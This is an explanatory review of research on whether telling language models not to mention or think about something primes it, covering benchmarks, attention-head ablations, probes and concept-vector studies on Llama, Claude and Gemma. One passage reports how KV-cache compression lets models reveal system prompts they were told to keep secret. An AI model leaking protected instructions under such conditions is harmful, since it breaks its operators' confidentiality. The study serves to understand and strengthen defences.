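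Suppose that "sheep" has a probability of 1/4 right after "The farm has many sheep", 1/16 right after "Do not mention sheep", and 1/1,024 after a long filler in both cases. The prohibition made the word four times less likely than the plain mention did, but its surprisal difference is still 6 bits, compared with 8 for the plain mention. Mann and colleagues argue that the longest fillers weaken the prohibition enough to reveal the word's natural probability. But the fillers also weaken the influence of the mention, and the surprisal difference can't separate that influence from the prohibition's.

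The comparison of filler types has a related problem, because the baseline, as defined, seems to average over all three types. A passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" more likely even when the word isn't forbidden, and against a shared baseline this ordinary effect of the topic would count as rebound. This could explain at least part of why semantic filler shows more rebound than the other types.

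The neutral prompts used for the suppression score would control for distance, because both prompts would have the same filler. But they leave out the whole sentence "Do not mention sheep", including the word "sheep". The scores, which Mann and colleagues didn't publish, could therefore have tested only the weaker form of the white bear effect, as in Rana's experiment. The abstract of the later version doesn't describe a condition that mentions the word without forbidding it. Ramnauth and Scassellati did include one when they measured concepts in a model's activations, and a forbidden concept generally scored lower than a mentioned one and far higher than an absent one.

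The scores also don't measure how often a model would use the word. A rise of 10 bits could take the word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, or from one in two thousand to one in two.

### Heads that amplify and heads that suppress

Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's score changed. About 27% of the heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely and 44% had no real effect. Most of the effects were tiny, and 15 to 20 of the model's more than 1,000 heads accounted for 80% or more of the total. The most influential heads shifted the word's score by up to 4 in either direction, which multiplies or divides its odds by about 55.

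Heads in layers 0 to 7 mostly suppressed the word. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. Heads from layer 20 on had little effect. Mann and colleagues conclude that the model first suppresses the word, as instructed, and that a few heads in the middle layers then partly undo the suppression.

The amplifying heads may have nothing to do with prohibitions, though. Many models have heads that copy words from earlier in the text, and these would raise the probability of "sheep" after any recent mention of it. Running the same test on a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them would show whether the same heads raise the probability there too.

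Some suppressing heads may be equally general. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, in detail. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism, called copy suppression, explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

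Mann and colleagues describe L10H7 as a head that lowers the probability of forbidden words, for example after a negative instruction. McDougall and colleagues found that the head is instead triggered when the model is about to predict a word already in the context. This can happen without a prohibition, as in the prompt "All's fair in love and".

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether such heads suppress false statements specifically. They used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", which GPT-2 can complete by copying the falsehood or by recalling the fact. Strengthening certain heads, including L10H7, made the true answer more common. But the same heads also suppressed copying when the first sentence was true, so they suppress copying in general.

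A forbidden word in the prompt can therefore trigger two opposite processes, copying and copy suppression, and neither requires the word "not". The balance between them could differ between models, which might explain some of the variation in ReboundBench results.

Copy suppression also complicates experiments that disable one head at a time. In another test, McDougall and colleagues disabled three heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence. Later heads made up for part of the loss. Two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because with less copying there was less for them to suppress. The effect of disabling one head therefore depends on how the others respond, and the separate effects of disabling 15 to 20 heads may not add up to the effect of disabling them all together. Mann and colleagues suggest that editing a few heads might reduce rebound, but they don't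 report trying it.

*How Language Models Process Negation* offers some support for the idea that attention in the middle of the network can work against a negation. Its experiments used a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, and prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention around layer 14 was necessary for getting these right. It mostly promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", and less often pushed down words related to the phrase itself. Attention around layer 17 favoured the wrong answer. When the researchers disabled long-range attention at the end of the prompt from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. (They chose the layer that gave the best result, so the gain is probably somewhat flattering.)

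The match with ReboundBench is only rough, because layer 14 is in the middle of the range where Mann and colleagues found the strongest amplifiers. The tasks also differ, since a model can turn "not gas" into "solid" or "liquid", but the "sheep" in "do not mention sheep" has no particular replacement.

### Prohibitions over a long conversation

ReboundBench used short templates and mostly old or small models. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 larger or newer models in a scripted debugging session. At turn 2, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every answer, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the model had to write a long report on the incident.

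Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron Super also broke the bullet-point rule more often as the conversation went on, while Gemma 4 31B kept to it throughout. The two kinds of rule may differ because a model that has already written the incident number in ten answers can copy it from them, whereas an absence of bullet points leaves nothing to copy.

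In some runs, Gamage added descriptions of 20 software tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. Across the models, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, not with the number of turns. In the two models where Gamage compared the tool descriptions with neutral ones of at least similar length, the content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62–100% of the added effect.

These prohibitions became less effective as text accumulated, whereas in most of ReboundBench the forbidden word became less likely. Both results make sense if distance weakens the effects of both the mention and the prohibition, so that the model returns towards what it would have done without them. "Sheep" is an unlikely next word in most places, so its probability falls as the effect of mentioning it weakens. Models often use bullet points in long reports (in Rana's terms, bullet points have high semantic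 pressure there), so they return as the prohibition weakens. Neither study tested this explanation directly. It also assumes that the text in between doesn't itself encourage or discourage the forbidden thing, but a retrieved document might.

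## Whether attention still reads a prohibited concept: tests on Llama, Mistral and Gemma

Rana and Mann and colleagues measured how likely a model was to write a forbidden word, but a concept could also stay active inside a model that never writes it. In a May 2026 study, Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured whether a classifier could detect the forbidden concept in the model's activations, how much attention the concept's tokens received, and whether the answers drifted towards the concept in meaning. They repeated part of the classifier test on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT.

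### One context, five prompts

The study used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords, self-harm and the white bear itself, and 136 contexts in which they might come up. Each context became five prompts. For the white bear, one context was "Describe an arctic environment", and the prompts continued like this:

| Condition | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Absent | None |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
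| Forbidden by name | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Forbidden by description | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Another concept forbidden | "Do not mention flowers." |

Unlike Rana's design, this one includes a condition that names the concept without forbidding it, so it can provide some evidence about the stronger form of the white bear effect. But the "mentioned" prompt actually requests the concept, which makes it a stricter comparison than a passing mention would be. The 1987 experiments similarly compared suppression with an order to think of the bear. A forbidden concept could score below a requested one and still score above one mentioned in passing.

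### What the probes found

The classifiers were linear probes, which multiply each entry of an activation by a learned weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a score, here between 0 (concept absent) and 1 (concept present). The examples for the white bear include "A polar bear stood near the ice shelf" and, without the concept, "The seal rested beside the frozen shoreline."

A prompt has one activation per token at each layer, so the researchers tried averaging them over the tokens that name the concept, averaging them over the whole prompt, and using the last token's alone. The probes were right about 83% of the time with either average and 78% with the last token.

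With the average over the concept's own tokens, the scores in Llama were:

| Layer | Absent | Forbidden by name | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.816 | 0.883 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| 24 | 0.224 | 0.854 | 0.881 |
| 28 | 0.279 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

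From layer 8 on, a forbidden concept scored far higher than an absent one and slightly lower than one mentioned without being forbidden. The prohibition lowered the score by at most 0.074, in layer 12, and by 0.024 at the end. The probe results therefore support the weaker form of the white bear effect and are mostly evidence against the stronger one.

There are some exceptions. For each way of choosing tokens, Ramnauth and Scassellati also report the layer where the prohibition differed most from absence:

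| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Forbidden by description | Forbidden by name | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those naming the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.556 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| Whole prompt | 1 | 0.160 | 0.664 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

At all three of these layers, the forbidden concept scored higher than the mentioned one. The first two gaps are small, and choosing the layer where prohibition had the largest effect favours a high score for the forbidden concept. The gap at the last token is large, but the wording could explain it. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the name, while "Include white bear in the description" puts three more words after it. In an early layer, few attention steps have passed information from earlier tokens to the last one. At the last token, the mentioned concept even scored below the absent one, which would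 be odd if the probe were measuring how strongly the model represented the concept.

In Mistral and Gemma, the researchers tested only the prohibition by description, using the whole prompt. Averaged over layers, the scores for absent, forbidden and mentioned concepts were 0.088, 0.459 and 0.550 in Mistral, 0.131, 0.537 and 0.708 in Gemma, and 0.138, 0.553 and 0.772 in Llama on the same measurement. The order is the same in all three models, but the forbidden and mentioned conditions differ in two ways, because the forbidden prompt describes the concept and prohibits it while the mentioned prompt names the concept and asks for it. Separating their effects would take a prompt that describes the concept and asks for it, such as a request for "a large white mammal living in arctic regions".

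### What a high probe score can mean

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the scores run from layer 0 to layer 32, so layer 0 is the activation each token starts with, before the first layer runs. "Bear" has the same activation there whether the prompt requests bears or forbids them, which is why both conditions score exactly 0.802. The gap between the forbidden and absent conditions is already 0.583 at layer 0, and it is 0.588 after all 32 layers.

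Most of this gap could therefore come from the word "bear" appearing in the prompt, which a text search would also reveal. The absent prompt doesn't contain the concept's tokens, so its score has to come from other words. The layers do change the score, but a high score after a prohibition doesn't show that the model has difficulty suppressing the concept.

When a prompt forbids the concept by description instead of by name, words such as "large", "white", "mammal" and "arctic" still point to a polar bear. In Mistral, the gap between this condition and the one where the concept is absent was largest at layer 0, where it was 0.526. In Llama it peaked at layer 1, at 0.511, although Ramnauth and Scassellati elsewhere give the peak as 0.529 at layer 32. Only Gemma's gap clearly peaked at the end, at 0.481 in layer 28. In all three models the gap was smaller in the middle layers than in the early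 and late ones, so the concept's representation does change across the layers, but the probes can't show how.

A probe that tests only for bears also can't distinguish "bear" from "not bear", so a model that has understood the instruction perfectly would still score high. *How Language Models Process Negation* trained a different classifier on Llama-3.1-8B, using the activation of the negated word or phrase. By layer 4, this classifier detected almost perfectly whether a negation came before that word or phrase. The tokens of a forbidden concept may therefore carry both the concept and the fact that it is negated.

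Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep a concept represented in order to avoid it, much like Wegner's monitoring process. That is possible, but a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested this in small models that had to match closing brackets to opening ones. Probes could read information such as how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information from the residual stream did not make accuracy collapse. Accuracy did collapse when attention to the one relevant opening bracket was blocked, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014. These models are far simpler than Llama, but the example shows why probe results need to be checked with an intervention. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not do this, and they say that their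 results are correlational.

### Attention to the forbidden tokens

Across 129 pairs of prompts, the concept's tokens received an average of 1.19% of the attention when the prompt requested the concept and about 1.00% when the prompt forbade it. The drop was small but very consistent. The different wording could account for some of it, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the request has more words after the concept's name than the prohibition does.

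The researchers also compared forbidding the concept with forbidding something else. The averages were 1.04% and 0.95% respectively, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.81). But the comparison used only seven pairs, perhaps because few prompts about flowers contain tokens about bears. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to +0.36 percentage points, which is consistent with anything from a fall of about a sixth to a rise of more than a third.

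Some heads went against the average and gave the concept's tokens more attention under a prohibition than under a request. The increase was 6.8 percentage points for head 4 in layer 14, and 5.9 and 5.3 points for two heads in layer 12. The ten heads with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15. Llama has about 1,000 heads, so these ten together raise the overall average by less than 0.04 points, and slightly lower attention in the other heads more than offsets that.

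Three of the ten heads, including head 4 in layer 14, also stood out when forbidding the concept was compared with forbidding something else, but this evidence is much weaker. The reported effect sizes and p-values are consistent with a test on the same seven pairs, and the p-value for head 4 was 0.0057. Among 1,000 heads, chance alone would produce about six p-values that low.

The increases over the request are too consistent to be chance, but they don't show what the heads do with the word. A head may copy "bear" forward and make it more likely, or it may read "bear" so that the model can avoid it. *How Language Models Process Negation* found that this model needs attention around layer 14 to handle "not" correctly, which points towards the second possibility. But Mann and colleagues found heads that raised a forbidden word's score in the same part of a closely related model.

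An attention weight measures how much of a token's value a head copies, but not what the value contains or what later layers do with it. Rana's results for Qwen2.5 are a reason to interpret these weights cautiously, because the forbidden word drew more attention than "do not" about as often when the model obeyed as when it failed.

### Did the answers drift towards the concept?

Ramnauth and Scassellati then had Llama answer the prompts. They counted the answers that named the concept and scored how close each answer was to it in meaning.

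| Condition | Answers | Named the concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Mentioned | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Forbidden by name | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Forbidden by description | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Another concept forbidden | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

Both kinds of prohibition suppressed mentions of the concept in the models' output. The count covers a fixed list of names for each concept, so it may miss related words. When Candussio and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b play Taboo with its reasoning on, the model never used a forbidden word but sometimes used another word with the same root.

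For matched prompts, forbidding a concept by name raised the similarity of the answers by 0.012 compared with not mentioning it, a tenth of the 0.120 increase from requesting the concept. Forbidding it by description had almost the same effect. The increase from forbidding a concept was largest for knives, passwords and self-harm. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Safety training alone could produce these answers, because developers teach models to respond this way when the subject comes up.

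In the last row of the table, forbidding something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the similarity to the original concept by 0.024, about twice as much as forbidding the concept itself. In the matched comparison, answers were 0.0115 less similar to a concept when the prompt forbade that concept than when it forbade another one (p = 0.001). Some of the drift may therefore come from adding any prohibition, whatever it forbids.

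However, this comparison hides some drift towards the concept. When nothing forbids the concept, about a tenth of the answers name it, which raises the average similarity. If answers naming the concept have an average similarity of 0.50 in every condition, the remaining answers would average 0.25 with no instruction, 0.27 with another concept forbidden and 0.28 with this one forbidden. By this rough estimate, forbidding the concept pulls answers that don't name it slightly towards it, but most of the effect comes from having any prohibition in the prompt. Comparing only the answers that don't name the concept would show whether this is right.

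### What happens when researchers change the attention

Researchers can test whether attention to a prohibition matters by blocking or strengthening that attention and looking at the output. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) came close to blocking it in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, though they were studying how to save memory. Compression methods delete some of a long prompt's stored keys and values, so later tokens can no longer attend to them.

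Chen and colleagues gave Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B system prompts containing a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a directive, which told it how to answer. They compressed only the system prompt, then asked the model to reveal it. With little compression, the models mostly kept it secret. As the compression methods deleted more entries, the models repeated more of the directive. At very high compression the leak shrank again, because the model had also lost the text it was supposed to hide.

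The models kept following the directive well while the defence failed. The two methods most likely to leak, StreamingLLM and SnapKV, had deleted far more of the defence than of the directive. When the researchers protected selected tokens from deletion, the defence worked better at the same level of compression.

So a prohibition seems to work only if the model can still attend to it when it answers. The result could have been different, because the directive came after the defence, and the directive's tokens could have encoded the prohibition when the model first read the prompt. But deletion can remove both "do not" and "reveal", so the experiment can't establish whether reading the forbidden part also primes the model to do it.

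Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, instead strengthened attention to the instruction. Their method adds a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. This multiplies each instruction token's attention weight by e^B relative to the rest of the prompt.

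In the invented example from the first section, "Do not mention bears" competed for attention with a 20-token passage that mentions bears five times. The warning received 17% of the attention, including 12% on its word "bears". A boost of B = 1 raises the warning's share to 35%, including 25% on "bears", so it strengthens the forbidden word along with the negation.

Across 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method matched or beat a plain instruction and the steering methods in the comparison, though too large a boost can make a model neglect the details of the user's question. The tasks cover emotions, personas, toxicity and truthfulness, among others, but do not test forbidden words. If the same result held for prohibitions, extra attention to the whole warning would help even though some of that attention goes to the forbidden word.

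Yoon and colleagues changed attention to particular words. In Gemma 3-12B, one head in layer 31 attends less to words like "Spain" when a question is negated, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" These words point to the original answer, Madrid. When the model answers the negated question correctly, their share of the head's attention falls from 36.3% without the negation to 8.6% with it. When the model wrongly repeats the original answer, the share falls only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

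A clear difference in attention between successes and failures can have little effect on the answer. In the failed cases, the researchers removed everything that a small set of such heads had copied from those words, but the model still repeated the original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the changes that negation causes in selected feed-forward neurons cut repetition to 58.6%, and adding the attention edit lowered it only to 57.6%.

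Rana's revised experiments support the same conclusion for an actual prohibition. Rana replaced Qwen2.5's attention output at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the output from a run without the prohibition. This changed the forbidden word's probability by no more than 10 percentage points at any layer. The prohibition's effect may be spread over several layers, or earlier tokens may already have combined the instruction with the question. Yoon and colleagues found that "not" affected Gemma's answer mostly through the words in between, such as "the capital of", and very little through direct attention from the final token.

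None of these experiments blocked attention to only the forbidden word in a prohibition and then counted how often the model wrote that word. Such a test would have to stop every later token from attending to the word, since any of them could copy its content and pass it on. It would also need separate runs that block "do not" and some unrelated words, to control for the damage that any blocking does. Blocking the forbidden word should make the model write it less often if reading it mainly primes the model to write it, and more often if the model mainly needs it to identify what to avoid.

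## Telling Claude and Gemma not to think about something

Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes scored the tokens of the prompt, so a high score could simply reflect words in the prompt that name or describe the concept. Another kind of experiment avoids this problem by having the model copy an unrelated sentence and measuring how active the concept is while the model writes. If the concept of bread is active while the model copies a sentence about a clock, the instruction earlier in the prompt is probably the cause.

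Researchers have tested this on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and on open models such as Google's Gemma. In both, "don't think about bread" leaves the concept of bread less active than "think about bread" does. The results differ on how active the concept remains compared with when bread is never mentioned.

### Concept vectors in Claude

Lindsey introduced the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; first version published by Anthropic in October 2025) as one of several tests of whether models can monitor and control their internal states. The prompt contains a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and instructions to write only that sentence while either thinking about a certain word or not thinking about it. Lindsey used 50 sentences and 50 words, including aquariums, bread and secrecy.

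To measure how active a word was, Lindsey built a concept vector for it in much the same way as a steering vector. Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Lindsey then calculated the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation of each token in the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the activation (4, 2) and the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) from the first section, the cosine similarity is 4/4.47, or 0.89.

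Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But in most of them, the representation was still above the baseline when they were told not to think about the word.

The gap between "think" and "don't think" usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4.1, the word's activity returned to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output. In the Claude 3 models, it stayed above the baseline in the final layer, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to say the word. Older and less capable models typically had a larger gap, but this doesn't mean they were better at suppression, since a stronger response to "think" also widens the gap.

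Lindsey also tried sentences that contain a negation but don't tell the model what to think about, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". Negating these sentences made little or no difference to the word's activity, but promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. So a "not" near the word isn't enough to lower its activity. The model seems to respond to what the prompt asks or encourages.

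The October 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a simple mechanism. Some attention heads probably copy information from earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would add a little information about aquariums to every later token. An instruction to think about aquariums could then change the keys of certain tokens to mark them as worth attending to, and an instruction not to could do the reverse. No one has confirmed this by tracing the heads involved.

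The baseline is weak because Lindsey compared the word's activity with that of unrelated words and didn't include a prompt that leaves the word out. A concept vector can be slightly similar to a sentence's activations by chance, so some of the activity that remained after "don't think" might have been there even if the prompt hadn't mentioned the word.

### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

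In July 2026, Anthropic published a second study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which used a different measure. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

It is a refinement of the logit lens, which Rana used to see what the model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens also takes the effect of the remaining layers into account. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation would change the final activations of the same token and of later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. The lens is then:

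lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J·h))

Here h is the activation and W is the conversion to word scores, as in the logit lens, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step.

For example, suppose moving an activation by 0.1 in some direction raises the later score of "lemon" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another. The average increase is 0.2, or 2 per unit. An activation with a component of 3 in that direction therefore adds 6 to the score of "lemon", before the rescaling. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on a particular context, leaving a general tendency to say the word.

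In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers, it switched to "edly", the next piece of text the model had to write.

The lens can only show words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he found the main evidence convincing but expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

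### "Ignore" and "don't think"

Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the copying experiment on several sizes of Claude. They counted a trial as positive if the target was the lens's top word at one or more layers and tokens of the copied sentence. Without an instruction, almost no trials were positive. When they told the model to think about the target, a substantial share were positive, and the share was generally higher in larger models. When they told the model to ignore the target, the share was much lower but still above zero.

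That is the weaker form of the white bear effect, because even an instruction to ignore something made it more active than saying nothing. To see how much of this came from the instruction and how much from the target's name, the researchers also compared four kinds of prompt, each with five to eight wordings:

| Prompt | Example | How often the target was the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | In most trials |
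| Mention | X appears with no instruction attached | In most trials, slightly less than "focus" |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a mention, in every model |

These results are for two tasks, thinking of something from a category and doing a sum in one's head. A third task, silently counting the characters in a line, was harder and didn't follow the pattern. Its results depended heavily on how the prompt asked for the count. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that were correct ranged from 14% to 56% across wordings.

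A passing mention therefore raised the activity almost as much as an instruction to concentrate. Forbidding the thought left the activity close to the level a mention produced. This is evidence for the weaker form of the white bear effect, in which a prohibition fails to undo the priming from its own words, and against the stronger form, in which it adds to that priming.

The result for "ignore" suggests that a model can reduce this priming if the prompt presents the concept as irrelevant. But the two prompts differ in several ways. "Whatever you do" adds emphasis, and "do not think" refers to the model's thoughts, while "irrelevant to this task" does not. The comparison can't show which difference matters.

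Gurnee and colleagues also tested what the lens showed when Claude tried not to think of each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept reached the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

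Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the trained model was registering its own failure, but add that the words could be a response to the instruction itself. Their data can't easily separate the two explanations because suppression almost never succeeded in this test. If "damn" also appeared in trials where the concept stayed out of the top words, that would be evidence against self-monitoring.

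### The Gemma replication

Also in July 2026, another researcher repeated Lindsey's experiment on Gemma 3 27B, using the same words, sentences and instructions. The researcher also added a comparison missing from Lindsey's experiment, a prompt that asked for the sentence without mentioning the concept.

Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 answers when the prompt told it to think about the concept, usually because it worked the concept into the sentence. When the prompt told it not to think about the concept, this fell to 4 of 2,500. The researcher dropped every concept-sentence pair with an inexact copy, which left 1,784 pairs. This probably removed some of the cases where "think" had the strongest effect.

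Measured with concept vectors, Gemma's activity after "don't think" was barely higher than when the prompt never mentioned the concept. The increase was at most a tenth of the increase after "think", which was itself small compared with the ordinary variation between unrelated words.

The researcher then used a natural language autoencoder, a trained system that turns an activation into a short written description. A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept. This part covered 8 concepts and 16 sentences.

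| Prompt | Average score over all tokens | Average of each answer's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about it | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Concept never mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

After "don't think", the average score was 30 times as high as without a mention, but only about 2% of the score for "think". The concept was absent from most descriptions from the "don't think" prompt, and where it did appear, it was usually at a single token. A third measure used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many separate features. The result was similar, with the features for the forbidden concept almost never becoming active. This evidence is less firm because the researcher checked only a few of these features by hand.

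The weaker form of the white bear effect, taken literally, also holds in Gemma, but it is very small. The experiment can't test the stronger form because it had no prompt that mentioned the concept without an instruction.

### Why Claude and Gemma gave different results

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the forbidden concept as much more active than a concept the prompt never mentioned. In Gemma, the two were almost the same. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

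| | Lindsey | Gurnee and colleagues | Gemma replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.1 | Mainly Claude 4.5 models | Gemma 3 27B |
| Prohibition | "Don't think about X" | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | "Don't think about X" |
| Main measure | Average similarity to a concept vector | Whether X was ever the lens's top word | Average similarity, and average score of written descriptions |
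| Comparison | Unrelated words | No instruction, and a bare mention | X never mentioned |
| Activity after the prohibition | Above baseline in most models | About the same as after a mention | Almost none |

The result seems to depend most on the model. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* (2026) reports the same experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. After "don't think", the concept was close to the level of unrelated words, though often slightly above it. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares "do not think about X" with no instruction in 25 open models. In most of them, the concept was no stronger than without an instruction, but a weak trace remained in some.

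Kowalski and colleagues also applied the Jacobian lens to 13 of these models, and in most of them the forbidden concept rarely appeared, so the lens doesn't always find strong activity after a prohibition. Lindsey found above-baseline activity in Claude without the lens. These results suggest a real difference between Claude and most of the open models, perhaps because of how Anthropic trains Claude. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the gap between "think" and "don't think" showed no clear trend with size across the 14 open models.

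The counting method probably also contributed. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the target anywhere in the sentence, while the main Gemma figures are averages over all its tokens. If a forbidden concept appears at one token out of ten in 60% of trials, a test of whether it ever appears gives 60%, but the average share of tokens is only 6%. The Gemma scores show the same effect on a smaller scale, averaging 1.2 over all tokens but 10.3 when only each answer's highest score is counted. The written descriptions may also leave out a faint trace of a concept when the activation mostly contains something else. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the lens picks up some kinds of features more readily than others.

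Phrasing mattered in Claude, where "irrelevant" worked much better than "do not think". But it is unlikely to explain the low activity in Gemma. In tests on 14 open models, versions of Anthropic's "concentrate", "irrelevant" and "whatever you do" prompts gave no more control over the concept vectors than Lindsey's original wording.

Gurnee and colleagues ran prompts without an instruction and found almost nothing, so the choice of baseline affects their result less than Lindsey's and can't explain the whole disagreement. A direct test would use the same wording, measure and baseline on both models, but outside researchers can't read Claude's activations.

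The difference between the two instructions, at least, also appears in other models. Nanda's team had "moderate success" in reproducing this part of the lens study on Qwen 3.6 27B. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that processes images as well as text. In layers 37 to 61, 95–99% of concepts were more active when the model was told to "imagine" them than when it was told "do not think about" them, while it wrote a fixed caption for a photo.

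### From thoughts to behaviour

In these copying tasks, the sentence always determined the next word, so the model had no reason to use the concept, and a trace of "aquariums" in the middle layers had almost no chance of changing the output. In the test with 40 concepts, Claude copied every sentence perfectly, even though the forbidden concept almost always appeared in the lens.

Gemma kept a forbidden concept almost inactive while copying an unrelated sentence, but a warning usually has to work when the task involves the forbidden thing. For example, a model told not to reveal a password may have to read a file that contains it and answer questions about that file, which it can't do well without representing the password in some way. The copying experiments don't show how well a prohibition works under those conditions.

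Small traces of the concept could matter more when the model writes freely than when it has to copy a given sentence, because they could change which word comes next. In Gemma, the concept was most active at tokens such as "the" and "of", where it could plausibly be the next word. Kowalski and colleagues also found that the activity left after a prohibition was strongest at punctuation and words like "the".

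The few copying errors that Gemma made after "don't think" went in the opposite direction. Told not to think about bread while copying "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", it replaced "bread" with "warm material" and "oven" with "heated compartment". The instruction applied only to Gemma's thoughts, but Gemma avoided writing the word, even though this meant disobeying the instruction to copy the sentence.

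It is also unclear whether developers should replace prohibitions with "ignore" wording. Telling Claude that a concept was irrelevant lowered the concept's activity, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether this makes unwanted behaviour rarer. For many behaviours, the wording wouldn't make sense as a rule. For example, "Passwords are irrelevant to this task" doesn't specify what a model should do when a user asks for a password.

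Gurnee and colleagues ran one experiment in which the model had to use or avoid a concept in its answer. Each prompt hinted at the concept without naming it. For example, one described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers used 63 items that Claude handled well in both versions, and ablated the lens's direction for the implied concept (here, France) at different depths.

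Ablating it late in the network, 75–92% of the way through, made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Ablating it earlier, at 38–54%, barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Ablating another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect, so general damage to the model can't explain most of the increase.

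In this task, the model used its early representation of France to avoid saying "France". This fits Ramnauth and Scassellati's suggestion that a model may have to represent a concept to avoid it. However, the test used hints and one-word answers. A prohibition that names the concept might depend less on this representation, because the model could attend to the name in the prompt instead.

An engineer combining a warning with steering might ablate a forbidden concept to reinforce an instruction not to mention it. This would probably help in late layers, but in earlier layers it could remove the information the model needs to follow the instruction.

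## Suppressing the same concept by steering and by prompt

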